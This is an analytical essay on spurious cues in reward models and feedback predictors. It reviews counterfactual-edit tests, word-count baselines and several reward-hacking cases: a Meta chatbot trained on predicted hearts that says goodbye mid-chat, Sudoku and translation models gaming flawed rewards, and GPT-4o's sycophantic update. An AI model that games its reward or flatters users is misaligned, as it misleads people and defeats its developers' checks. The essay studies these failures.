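The most direct test is a counterfactual edit, which adds or removes one cue and keeps the rest of the text's meaning. The quantity of interest is the average of

score(text with the cue) − score(same text without it)

over many texts. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, call this the average treatment effect. They also separate the effect of removing an attribute from texts that have it from the effect of adding it to texts that don't. These can differ a lot. Deleting the link from the offer of a free textbook could lower its score even if adding a link to "Me too!" doesn't raise that reply's score.

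A program can delete a link marker, but changing the tone of a reply requires rewriting it. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) treats perfect edits of this kind as unattainable and uses a language model's rewrites as approximations. Such rewrites often change more than intended. When Reber and colleagues asked GPT-4o to change only the sentiment of a text, it nearly always corrected typos as well.

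Rewriting a text to change one cue can change other things too, so the remedy is to rewrite it twice. Suppose a friendly reply with typos scores 0.50. A language model makes it unfriendly but also corrects the typos, and the score rises to 0.52, as if friendliness had lowered it. The language model then makes the reply friendly again without restoring the typos, and the score rises to 0.60. Neither rewrite contains typos, so the estimated effect of friendliness is the difference between their scores, 0.08.

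The correction works if the unwanted changes are equally likely in both directions and affect the score independently of the attribute. It would fail if the language model also made every friendly version longer, because the two rewrites would then differ in both length and friendliness.

### From candidate features to verified edits

UNMASK automates several of these steps. GPT-4o reads small batches of examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns that might predict the label. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any text, and another language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the code. For MNLI, this produced 625 candidates, of which 172 remained after Ravuru and Srivastava removed faulty code and near-duplicates.

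They computed these 172 features for 5,000 examples. For each feature and label, Fisher's exact test gives the probability of an association at least as strong as the observed one if the two were unrelated. They used 70% of the examples to find associations and required each one to replicate on the other 30%. To correct for the number of tests, they used the Benjamini-Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false positives among the accepted features and is less strict than Bonferroni. They then grouped features that tended to occur together and kept the ten highest-scoring ones.

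*UNMASK* also required an odds ratio of at least 1.5. One of the ten features is a negation word in the hypothesis, with an odds ratio of 2.86 for contradiction. About 32% of the contradictions contain such a word, compared with about 14% of the other pairs. The odds are 0.32/0.68 for contradictions and 0.14/0.86 for the other pairs, a ratio of nearly three. The paper's introduction gives 2.86 as the figure for "never", but the detailed results show that it applies to a list of 21 words, including "not", "no" and "don't".

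After the screen described earlier, GPT-4o edits each example to remove the feature without changing the correct label. The feature's code checks that the feature is gone, and Qwen3-32B judges the label of the new version without being told the original label. If an edit fails either check, GPT-4o tries again with feedback. A model counts as relying on the feature if the edits lower the probability it assigns to the label associated with the feature by more than 3 percentage points on average and the drop is statistically significant at the 1% level.

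These are five of the ten features:

| Feature | Label it predicts | Odds ratio | Edited pairs | BERT relies on it | RoBERTa relies on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than half the words shared | implies | 3.18 | 188 | yes | yes |
| Negation word in the hypothesis | contradicts | 2.86 | 421 | yes | yes |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | neither | 3.26 | 93 | yes | yes |
| "Is", "are", "was" or "there" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | contradicts | 5.39 | 78 | yes | not shown |
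| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | contradicts | 10.01 | 27 | not shown | not shown |

Only BERT passed the test for the fourth feature. The change for RoBERTa was close to zero. Both networks trained on the same examples, so counts from those examples could not explain the difference.

The last feature has the highest odds ratio but didn't pass the test for either network. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as evidence that a strong association in the data doesn't guarantee that a model relies on the feature. That is true, but this feature is poor evidence for it. Its average drop was 7.4 points, nearly as large as the 7.9 for negation words, and it failed because 27 pairs were too few to rule out chance. They calculated that a test of that size had only a 34% chance of detecting such an effect.

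Faulty edits may account for part of the effect of some features that passed. A person checked 100 accepted edits and found that the label was still correct in 94, including 45 of the 50 from MNLI. The five MNLI failures were borderline, such as replacing "never" with "rarely", which can turn a contradiction into "neither". A competent model should lower its probability of contradiction after such an edit. If 10% of the edits changed the label this way and the probability fell by 80 points each time, the average would fall by 8 points even if the model didn't rely on the feature. Under a more lenient count, none of the 50 failed, so faulty edits probably contribute less than this.

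### When edits change nothing

Ravuru and Srivastava also tested BERT on two collections of movie reviews. The ten features in each were mostly words like "terrible" and "excellent", and the features' average odds ratio was about 5, higher than for most of the MNLI features. Thirteen of the twenty features occurred often enough to test. The edits showed no reliance on any of the thirteen, and the average change in probability was under 1 point.

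The edits show only that the model didn't need any one sentiment word when others expressed the same opinion, not that it ignores sentiment words. The edit had to remove "terrible" and keep the review negative, so the rest of the review still had to express a negative opinion. When Ravuru and Srivastava instead erased the information about these features from the model's internal representations, its accuracy on one collection fell from 92% to 72%.

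One feature in the results on toxic comments, interjections and exclamatory words, is closer to "lol". Removing these words lowered BERT's probability that a comment was toxic by 24 points. But if a comment had several of the ten features, the edit removed them all, so some of that drop could come from removing an insult. When the edits removed only the interjections, the effect on BERT was no longer statistically significant.

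UNMASK can find only features that fit in a line of code, such as word lists, counts and lengths, so it would miss a pattern like "changes the subject" or "sounds condescending".

### What the data-only run found

Ravuru and Srivastava ran only the first half of the procedure on RewardBench 2, a benchmark of prompts with better and worse answers for testing reward models. They proposed features and tested whether these were associated with the preferred answers, but didn't test any reward model.

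In the Focus subset, nine of the ten strongest features concerned length or layout. Answers of more than 300 words were more likely to be rejected (odds ratio 6.4), as were answers with more than three bullet points. In the Factuality subset, section headings were associated with the preferred answer. In the subset on following precise instructions, none of the 95 candidates passed.

These results describe only the benchmark's answers, so they can't establish Ravuru and Srivastava's claim that the results recover known biases of reward models. A reward model could score well on the Focus subset by penalising length or by recognising answers that stray from the question.

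In the Safety subset, apologetic words such as "sorry" had an odds ratio of 25.5 for the preferred answer, probably because the right response to many of these prompts is to refuse. This is likely a false alarm, since the apology is a surface cue that accompanies a relevant difference in content, the refusal. Removing "sorry" while keeping the refusal would show whether a particular reward model responds to the apology or the refusal.

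### Repeating the link deletion

The DialogRPT researchers deleted a link marker from one reply and reported that its score dropped slightly. The same test would be much more informative on several hundred replies:

1. Draw replies with a link at random from threads that the network didn't train on, with at most one reply per thread. Don't choose them by their scores.
2. Before scoring anything, have someone mark each link as essential, as in the offer of a free textbook, or incidental, as in a complete explanation that also cites a source.
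3. Delete the marker with a program, along with any empty brackets it leaves behind. Read a sample of the edited replies to check that they are still fluent.
4. Score both versions under the same post, using the raw score h. If the software returns σ(h), a number s between 0 and 1, then ln(s/(1 − s)) recovers h.
5. Make a control edit to each original reply by deleting a different word that adds little, such as "just", and score that version too.
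6. Add the marker to replies that offer nothing, such as "Me too!", and measure the change.

For each reply, let d be the original score minus the score without the link. The 95% interval for the average is

mean of d ± 1.96 × s_d / √n

where s_d is the standard deviation of d and n is the number of replies. Suppose 400 replies have a mean drop of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.80. The standard error is 0.04, so the interval runs from 0.12 to 0.28. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a drop of 0.20 means that the network gives the original a 55% chance of beating its own copy without the link.

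Deleting any text could cause part of that drop. If the control edit lowers the score by 0.05 on average, the link accounts for about 0.15. The interval for this difference should be calculated from the difference between the two drops for each reply, because both edits start from the same text.

The number of replies determines how small an effect the test can detect. With a standard deviation of 0.80, the test needs about 500 replies for an 80% chance of detecting an average drop of 0.10. Finding no drop in a test on 30 replies is therefore only weak evidence that the network doesn't rely on links.

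The average can also hide opposite effects. For example, a link might raise the score of advice but lower the score of a joke. The results should therefore include the shares of replies whose scores rose and fell, and separate averages for essential and incidental links. If the network relies on the link itself, deleting an incidental link should lower the score about as much as deleting an essential one, and adding a link to "Me too!" should raise its score. If only deleting essential links lowers the score, the network is more likely responding to what the reply offers.

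## Does the check work on reward models trained on preference judgments?

The check is good at finding faults in preference data but less useful for finding out what a reward model has learned from that data. In one recent case, a formatting fault let a model score about 98% on held-out pairs, and counting punctuation marks would have exposed the fault. But a reward model can respond to a cue quite differently from the people whose judgments it should predict, and counting words in the training data can't reveal that.

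In preference data, unlike in vote and click data, language models usually write both answers, so "lol" and "upvote" are rare. Ravuru and Srivastava's counts on RewardBench 2 suggest that length and layout matter more than interjections. A baseline for preference data should therefore count layout marks as well as words.

Unlike forum readers, the judges compare answers to the same prompt, so posting time can't explain which one wins. They may also follow instructions. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) told their judges to pay close attention to content and formatting. If a bulleted answer wins, that instruction may be part of the reason.

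### Faults that simple counts can find

The 98% comes from a method called LoRe, which adapts a reward model to individual users. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, wanted to compare LoRe with their own method and found a fault in LoRe's published code. The code stored each preferred answer as plain text but each rejected answer as a list, so only the rejected answer had brackets, quotation marks and commas around it in the model's input. A model could pick the preferred answer every time by avoiding the brackets.

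Testing on held-out pairs did not reveal the fault, because those pairs had it too. When Eldagla and colleagues stored both answers as plain text, accuracy fell from about 0.98 to about 0.59, no better than the pretrained reward model LoRe was meant to improve on.

They don't say they found the fault by counting words. A bag-of-words model that kept punctuation would have put a large negative weight on the bracket and scored nearly as well as LoRe. One that dropped punctuation, as scikit-learn does by default, could have scored far lower, and the gap would have looked like evidence that LoRe had learned more than word counts.

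Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, did use simple counts, and these exposed a problem in their own control data. They had trained reward models on 1,000 pairs in which harmful advice beat sound advice. To separate the effects of the harmful content from those of the training procedure, they also trained a control on 1,000 pairs of sound medical answers in which the politer answer won. The counts for the control pairs were:

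| | Preferred answer | Other answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mean length in tokens | 138.5 | 107.2 |
| Mean number of hedging words | 6.05 | 4.43 |
| Share with an exclamation mark | 41% | 0% |

A rule that picks the answer with an exclamation mark, and guesses when neither has one, would be right on about 70% of these pairs (0.41 + 0.59/2). So the control model may have learned to prefer politeness, exclamation marks, length or hedging. The politer answers also tended to have less specific content. In one pair about afternoon headaches, only the less polite answer mentioned caffeine withdrawal and eye strain.

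There is some evidence that the control model learned to score hedged answers higher. On a separate set of 799 pairs of harmful and sound advice, Puri and Prakash correlated the difference in hedging words with the difference in score. Spearman's ρ was 0.07 for the original reward model and 0.26 for the control. The harmful answers in this set contain more hedging words on average, which may be why the control scored the harmful answer higher in 9.5% of pairs, while the original model never did. Removing the hedges and scoring the answers again would test this directly.

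The harmful training sets were much better balanced. Their preferred answers were 6% to 9% shorter than the others and had almost the same number of hedging words. But answers that match on these two counts can still differ in hundreds of other words, which a bag-of-words baseline would check together. Its word list would again need careful reading, because a word that looks like a matter of style can be part of the advice itself, as when one harmful answer calls an emergency visit after a child's first seizure "unnecessary".

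### The missing baseline

The most direct check would be to train a bag-of-words regression on preference pairs and compare its accuracy with a reward model's. A search of preprints found no study from 2025 or 2026 that does this and reports the accuracy, though one may exist.

*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022) comes fairly close to this check. It describes a reward model that receives a question, one person's opinion and a proposed consensus statement, and predicts how much that person will like the statement. The researchers compared it with six simple baselines, one of which used TF-IDF and cosine similarity to measure how much two texts use the same words. This baseline presumably favours statements that share words with the person's opinion. It doesn't learn from the preference data which words tend to appear in preferred statements,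 as a bag-of-words regression would.

It also leaves out common English words. Scikit-learn's list of these words includes "not", so "I support the tax" and "I do not support the tax" become identical. This is a serious handicap when predicting whether someone will agree.

Length baselines are easier to find. Eldagla and colleagues tested one on 66,540 held-out pairs from Community Alignment, a dataset in which people choose among several answers from the same language model. Picking the answer with more words was right 50.8% of the time, and picking the one with more characters, 49.6%. On another held-out set from the same dataset, their model was right on 70.5% of pairs, so it must use much more than a general preference for longer answers.

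The result doesn't rule out a preference for length that depends on the prompt, because opposite preferences could cancel out, as in the earlier example of "thanks".

### Why a near-zero correlation may mean little

HH-RLHF is a public Anthropic dataset of about 169,000 pairs of conversations. The two conversations in a pair usually differ only in the last reply. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) found that preference correlated at 0.017 with positive sentiment and −0.007 with politeness markers. The preferred texts were only about three words longer.

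These figures may understate the differences between replies because Oprea and Bâra seem to have measured whole conversations. The texts average about 950 characters, and 72% to 73% of them count as refusals, both high for single replies. If the texts are whole conversations, each pair shares most of its text, which makes differences in the last reply harder to detect.

The correlations also seem to compare all the preferred texts with all the rejected ones, ignoring how they are paired. Suppose every preferred reply has exactly one more polite word than the rejected reply in its pair, but the number of polite words varies between conversations with a standard deviation of 5. The correlation over all the texts would be about 1/(2 × 5), or 0.1, even though picking the politer reply in each pair would always be right. A regression on the differences within pairs would find this pattern.

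Oprea and Bâra then gave ten language models four extra numbers for each answer: its length, its toxicity, whether it was a refusal, and how similar it was to the prompt. The best model's pairwise accuracy rose from 72% to 83%, even though each number differed little between preferred and rejected texts. They suggest the numbers are informative in combination. That is possible, but they don't report how accurately the four numbers predict preferences without the text. This baseline would show whether the numbers contain enough information to explain such a large gain.

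In one of Oprea and Bâra's examples, a user says they feel better when drunk. The preferred answer suggests breathing exercises instead of alcohol, and the rejected answer expresses happiness that the user is enjoying it. Using SHAP, a method that divides the credit for a prediction among the words, they found that "alcohol" contributed 0.72 to the score of the preferred answer and 0.14 to that of the rejected one. A regression on word counts would miss this difference because it would give the word the same weight in both answers.

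### When the model and the people disagree

Comparing how a reward model and people rate the same edited answers can show whether the model's scores match people's preferences. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this for five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness.

The researchers used 100 queries for each feature. GPT-4o answered each query, rewrote its answer to add more of the feature, for example by making it longer, and then rewrote that version to remove the feature. Following Reber and colleagues, the researchers compared the two rewrites. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Four reward models, all trained on the same preference data, scored the same answers.

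Across the five features, the average correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a strong reward model. If one answer in each pair has the feature, this roughly means that people picked that answer about 44% of the time and the model picked it about 68% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the features as nearly three times more predictive of the models' preferences than of people's. That comparison ignores whether the correlations are positive or negative, and so omits that people leaned slightly against the features while the model favoured them.

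The averages also hide large differences between features. The first column of figures below comes from a sample of 2,500 training pairs and includes only the pairs in which one answer had the feature and the other didn't. The other two columns come from the edited pairs.

| Feature | Answer with it won in training data | Reward models preferred it | People preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| List formatting | 65.5% | 89.5% | about 90% |
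| Jargon | 54.4% | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Greater length | not reported | 60.1% | 33.7% |

The reward models strongly prefer lists, but so do people, so this test gives little reason to worry about that preference. A count of the training data would have made lists look like the most worrying cue.

Answers with jargon won slightly more often in the training data, so a count would suggest that people mildly like jargon. In the edited pairs, people chose the plainer answer about four times out of five, while the reward models were almost evenly split. The models' error seems to be more a missing penalty for jargon than a preference for it. Technical terms in the training data may often accompany real expertise, whereas in the edited pairs they mostly replace plain words, as when "helps maintain healthy blood pressure" becomes a phrase about "hemodynamic homeostasis".

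The human judgments are noisy, however. Bharadwaj and colleagues measured agreement by counting a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3. Agreement on length averaged 71.9%, below the 75% expected from three people flipping coins. Ties may have lowered the figure, but the majority's choice in any single length pair is still not very reliable. The overall preference for shorter answers is more reliable, because a split of about two to one over 89 pairs is unlikely to be chance.

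This matters for another of the study's main results, that the models disagreed with the majority on 39.4% of evaluations. Some of that disagreement must come from noise in the votes, so even an excellent model would not get close to zero. A further weakness affects the vagueness result, one of the largest gaps, because the questions needed expert knowledge and were judged by three of the researchers, who knew what the study was about.

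### A correction can overshoot

Bharadwaj and colleagues also tried to correct the reward models. They took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, rewrote the losing answer to add it, and trained the models to still reject the rewritten version.

Disagreement with people fell by 17 percentage points for jargon (95% interval 3 to 31) and by 23 for vagueness (9 to 36). It fell by 3 points for length and rose by 4 or 5 for list formatting and flattery, but these three changes were within the margin of error.

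Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute these rises to overcorrection. Before the extra training, the models favored lists about as much as people did and favored flattery somewhat less than people did. But in the new pairs the answer with the added feature is always the rejected one, so the training pushed the models further from people's preferences. A developer who finds a cue with a word count and trains it away without asking people whether they prefer it could make the same mistake.

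### Why do reward models rely on simple cues?

A reward model can lower its training loss on most pairs by relying on a simple cue, and a large model can memorise the exceptions. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) found evidence of this pattern in two datasets, Community Alignment and PRISM, the second of which contains people's ratings of answers from 21 language models.

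They trained the same reward model 25 times on different subsets of each dataset, so that every pair was in the training data 20 times and held out five times. Their measure of memorisation for a pair is

average P(correct) when trained on the pair − average P(correct) when the pair is held out

Suppose people preferred a one-word answer to a long one. If the reward models give the right outcome a probability of 0.9 after training on this pair but 0.2 when it is held out, the pair scores the difference, 0.7, because the models have to memorise it. A pair in which the longer answer won might have probabilities of 0.95 and 0.85 and score only 0.1, because the models can predict it from a general rule.

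To find out which pairs needed memorising, Verhoeven and colleagues measured 84 features of each answer and trained a small network to predict the memorisation scores from the differences between the two answers. On unseen pairs, the reward models tended to favour longer, more complex answers and ones that did what the user asked. The models had to memorise many of the pairs in which people preferred a short answer or a refusal. High accuracy on the training data can therefore hide a crude rule that shows up only on new pairs.

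The reward models also used information about how the researchers had collected the data. In PRISM, the strongest predictor was which language model had written each answer. The reward models were not given the language models' names, so they must have relied on the models' styles. In Community Alignment, the reward models did much worse on unseen pairs from people with at most a secondary education. Almost all of these people were recruited in a second round, and Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the reward models had memorised traits of this group from its prompts and choices.

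The reward models also learned most from the easy pairs, where people strongly preferred one answer. Training on such a pair raised the model's confidence on that pair a lot but did little for similar held-out pairs. The Bradley-Terry penalty may encourage this, because it keeps falling as the score gap widens, even when the model already ranks the pair correctly. The effect is less surprising in PRISM, where the training objective also included the size of people's preference.

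Verhoeven and colleagues stress that these results are associations. Each held-out probability is also an average over only five models. The main experiments used a small language model with about 1 billion parameters, but a reduced version of the experiments with a larger model led to the same conclusions.

The result about writing style matters here because each language model uses certain words unusually often. A bag-of-words baseline could therefore do well on PRISM by identifying which model wrote an answer and learning which models people like. Its word list would then consist of words typical of one model, and adding them to another model's answer might have no effect. PRISM makes this easy to check, because the answers in the first turn of a conversation come from different models, while those in later turns come from the same one. If the baseline is accurate on first turns but close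 to 50% on later ones, it has probably learned to identify the models.

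## What happens when a system is trained to please the feedback predictor?

Training a chatbot against a feedback predictor makes it write more of whatever raises the predicted score, whether or not its answers improve. When researchers at Meta trained a chatbot to get heart reactions, it got up to 28% more of them, but it also said goodbye about four times as often, sometimes to people who weren't leaving. A word count of the training data would have flagged "bye" beforehand.

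### Training on hearts

Users of Meta's chatbot can attach a heart to any of its messages, and they do so for about one in a thousand. Han and colleagues built a training set of one million messages, raised the share with hearts to 10%, and trained an 8-billion-parameter model to predict which messages had one. The model's input included up to ten earlier turns of the conversation.

On 5,000 later conversations, the predictor had an AUROC of 0.85, meaning it scored a random message with a heart above a random message without one 85% of the time. The two messages usually come from different conversations, so the predictor can rank them correctly by detecting a happy conversation instead of a good reply.

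The researchers then scored ten versions of the chatbot on the same 10,000 prompts. Across the versions, the average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in how often live users gave the chatbot hearts. None of these versions had been trained directly on hearts.

Finally, they trained three copies of a larger chatbot. All three had a weight of 0.7 on a helpfulness reward and 0.3 on a safety reward, and they differed only in the weight on predicted hearts:

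| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in live heart rate | baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
| Mean predicted chance of a heart | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Mean helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

At the baseline rate, a million prompts yield only about 1,000 hearts. The 95% interval is 0.7% to 18.7% for the smaller gain and about 19% to 37% for the larger one. Both intervals are calculated as if prompts were independent, but one person may send many, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

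Han and colleagues describe the fall in helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but these percentages mean little because Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero. If the reported scores are raw, the gap of 0.25 means a baseline answer has about a 56% chance of beating one from the most heavily trained copy.

### Goodbyes in the middle of a chat

The two copies trained on hearts wrote more cheerfully and asked about half as many follow-up questions, such as "How can I help you further?" In one example, a user returns to an earlier conversation and says hello. The baseline reply asks how it can help, while the reply with the higher predicted score says it was nice chatting and wishes the user a wonderful day. With a weight of 0.3, some conversations turned into strings of farewells, including one where a user typed gibberish several times in a row and got a goodbye each time.

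Han and colleagues trace this habit to the training data, where messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart. They had also checked length, a more familiar problem, and found little cause for concern. Message length had a correlation of only 0.10 with the predictor's score, and the chatbot's average reply length changed by 2% or less.

A confounder probably explains much of the link between "bye" and hearts. A satisfied user says thanks, the chatbot says goodbye, and the user adds a heart before leaving. A chatbot can add "bye" to any reply, but that doesn't make the user satisfied or ready to leave.

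### How much of the gain came from "bye"?

Assume that adding "bye" to a reply doubles its chance of a heart and that nothing else changes. The share of replies with "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and each of those additional replies gains about one average reply's worth of hearts. The heart rate therefore rises by

(0.028 − 0.0072) × (2 − 1) ≈ 0.021

or about 2 of the 28 percentage points. For the copy with a weight of 0.1, the same sum gives 1.3 of the 9.7 points.

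The assumption probably overstates the effect of "bye", since part of the doubling comes from satisfied users. But if the researchers measured the doubling after raising the share of hearts to 10%, the ratio among live messages would be about 2.25, and "bye" would explain slightly more, 2.6 points. To explain all 28 points, "bye" would have to make a heart about 16 times as likely, so the most visible hack accounts for only a small part of the gain.

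Some of the rest may come from a warmer tone that people like. But the count includes only "bye" and leaves out other goodbyes, such as "take care" and "have a wonderful day". The drop in questions could also matter more than the added goodbyes. Suppose 40% of baseline replies ended with a question and those replies got hearts half as often as the others. Halving the number of replies that end with a question would raise the heart rate by 12.5%, again assuming that the question itself causes the difference.

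Shorter conversations could also raise the rate. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) describes how a model can improve a metric by changing which prompts people send, without answering any given prompt better. Han and colleagues measured hearts per message. If people give one heart at the end of each conversation, shortening conversations from ten messages to eight raises that rate by 25% with no extra hearts. Counting hearts per user would have tested this explanation.

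### What a word table could have shown

If "bye" was as common in the training data as in the baseline's replies, about 7,200 of the million messages would have contained it. Roughly 1,440 of those would have had hearts, compared with an expected 720. The z-test that Gardner and colleagues used would then give a z of about 28, far above their strict threshold of about 5.

A table that kept punctuation would also have shown whether messages with question marks got fewer hearts. Han and colleagues don't report this, but the drop in follow-up questions suggests that those messages did get fewer.

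Neither entry would have proved that something was wrong, because a heart is a natural reaction to a friendly goodbye. The developer would still have had to notice that a chatbot can say goodbye at any point. Before any chatbot training, the developer could then have tested the predictor with a counterfactual edit, adding a farewell to several hundred mid-conversation answers and checking whether their scores rose.

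The table could not have predicted the repeated farewells. They were most common when the user's message was unclear, and the word counts don't include that message. Presumably, earlier versions of the chatbot rarely answered gibberish with a goodbye, so the data would have contained few examples.

Counting words in the chatbot's own replies would have given a second warning. Its use of "bye" had already nearly tripled at a weight of 0.1, even though Han and colleagues saw no repeated farewells at that weight.

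### Why a correlation of 0.95 did not rule this out

With only ten versions, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.95 runs from about 0.80 to 0.99. Even a perfect correlation would not have ruled out that the predictor relies on a surface cue.

Suppose three versions of a chatbot write friendly replies 20%, 30% and 40% of the time, and only friendly replies get hearts. One friendly reply in twenty contains "bye", and no other reply does. A predictor that only counts "bye" would find it in 1%, 1.5% and 2% of replies. These rates rise in proportion to the heart rates, so the correlation between them would be 1. But a fourth version trained to raise this predictor's score could put "bye" in every reply and score far higher without being any friendlier.

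Averaging also hides mistakes about single messages. If the predictor overrates some replies and underrates others, the errors can cancel out over 10,000 prompts, but training a system to please the predictor pushes it toward the overrated replies.

Meta's predictor didn't fail as badly as the one in this example. Its mean score rose by 18% and 33% for the two trained copies, while live hearts rose by 9.7% and 28%. The comparison is rough, because the extra hearts in the training data put the scores on a different scale from live rates, but both predicted gains fall within the intervals for the actual ones. The predictor was still forecasting hearts fairly well, so much of the problem came from using hearts as the goal. A more accurate predictor of hearts could also have given goodbyes high scores.

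### When a few bad examples take over

An earlier experiment, on a task where the right answer is known, shows how far training can magnify a small fault. In *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022) trained a small network to complete Sudoku grids. Its reward came from a classifier trained on a million examples to tell valid grids from invalid ones. The researchers had deliberately labelled 500 invalid grids as valid, and those were the only grids in the data that ended in 7.

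The classifier was right on 99.3% of test grids, but it accepted all 1,000 new invalid grids that ended in 7. After being trained to raise the classifier's score, the network ended about 85% of its grids in 7, and fewer than 15% of its grids were valid. A network that instead learned to imitate the grids labelled valid got 74.7% right, even though those grids included the same 500 bad examples that the classifier had learned from.

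A plain bag-of-words baseline would probably miss this fault, because valid grids contain many sevens and only the digit in the last position matters. Counting final digits would expose it immediately.

Pang and colleagues found a similar problem in Chinese-to-English translation, where they rewarded each word based on experts' error markings. The experts had marked 98.3% of ellipses as free of errors. During training, the share of translations containing an ellipsis rose above three quarters. BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, never exceeded 21.0, compared with 23.1 for ordinary training.

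In another run, the word "conduct" spread, producing phrases like "conduct the evidence". "Conduct" made up only about one in 10,000 words in the reward data, but experts had marked about 95% of its uses as error-free. A word table would have listed both items, probably among many harmless ones. Pang and colleagues suspect that suppressing particular words would only lead the model to overuse others. In a further run, "in accordance with" began to spread.

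A bag-of-words baseline can't reveal some faults because they involve kinds of examples that are missing from the training data. In another Sudoku experiment, every grid in the classifier's training data ended in 1. The classifier wrongly accepted one of 1,000 invalid grids ending in 1, but 659 of 1,000 ending in other digits. Similarly, the shortest news summary in the reward data had seven tokens, and after training more than 90% of the model's summaries had two or fewer. The repeated goodbyes may be another such fault.

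These experiments used small models, and for the Sudoku runs the researchers chose the settings that gave the highest reward. The results show that such failures can happen, but not how often to expect them.

### Ranking answers instead of training on the score

Another group at Meta later decided against training directly on predicted reactions. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model for character chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The group found that people tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries are common. People also often give no thumbs-up to a clarifying question but give one to the final answer, so the predictor favours long answers over questions. The group kept two predictors, one for thumbs-up and one for continuing the conversation, but used them only to help choose which answers to include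 in the training data.

A failed release contributed to that decision. The group's main reward model, trained on annotators' preferences, scored version 12 above its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons on users' prompts. In the live test, engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. On internal prompts, the reward model had scored version 12 higher only 43.7% of the time, which could have served as a warning. The group now treats a win rate above 65% as a sign of overfitting.

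Nie and colleagues also use something close to a word table. They compare how often features such as "I feel like", emojis and lists appear in preferred and rejected replies, then track the same features in the chatbot's output after each stage of training.

A cue can become more common in a chatbot's replies even when the reward model never receives it, which makes such counts harder to interpret. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the replies before the reward model scored them, yet the average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They conclude that the chatbot was copying the style of earlier turns, but emojis might also accompany wording that the reward model scores highly.

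Using a predictor only to choose among answers is milder than training on its score, but it still has risks. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (Zhu, Cahn and colleagues, 2026) studied a mental health chatbot using a predictor of many user behaviours. Choosing the reply most likely to make the user agree raised the predicted chance that the user would return by 1.47 percentage points, compared with 1.54 for a balanced combination of 26 signals. But when replies were chosen for agreement, users' messages became 2.4 words shorter and mentioned less distress. Zhu and colleagues interpret this as people disclosing less rather than feeling better.

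Training a chatbot directly on the balanced combination lengthened its replies from 116 to 253 words without adding much content. Choosing among existing candidates can't produce replies that different from what the chatbot already writes. These comparisons all used simulated users, and a second model predicted whether those users would return.

### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28, three days after completing the release.

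OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which involved memory and fresher data, together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It doesn't say how much each change contributed, but it says user feedback can favour agreeable answers and so probably amplified the shift. OpenAI's shorter *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* blames too much focus on short-term feedback.

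Offline evaluations of the update had looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release check for sycophancy and went ahead. An A/B test based on users' approval is a poor check on a model trained partly on users' approval, because the test and the training can favour the same agreeable answers.

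OpenAI doesn't report word counts. Counting the words in answers that got a thumbs-up might have revealed stock praise, but not undeserved agreement, because "you're right" looks the same whether or not the user is right.
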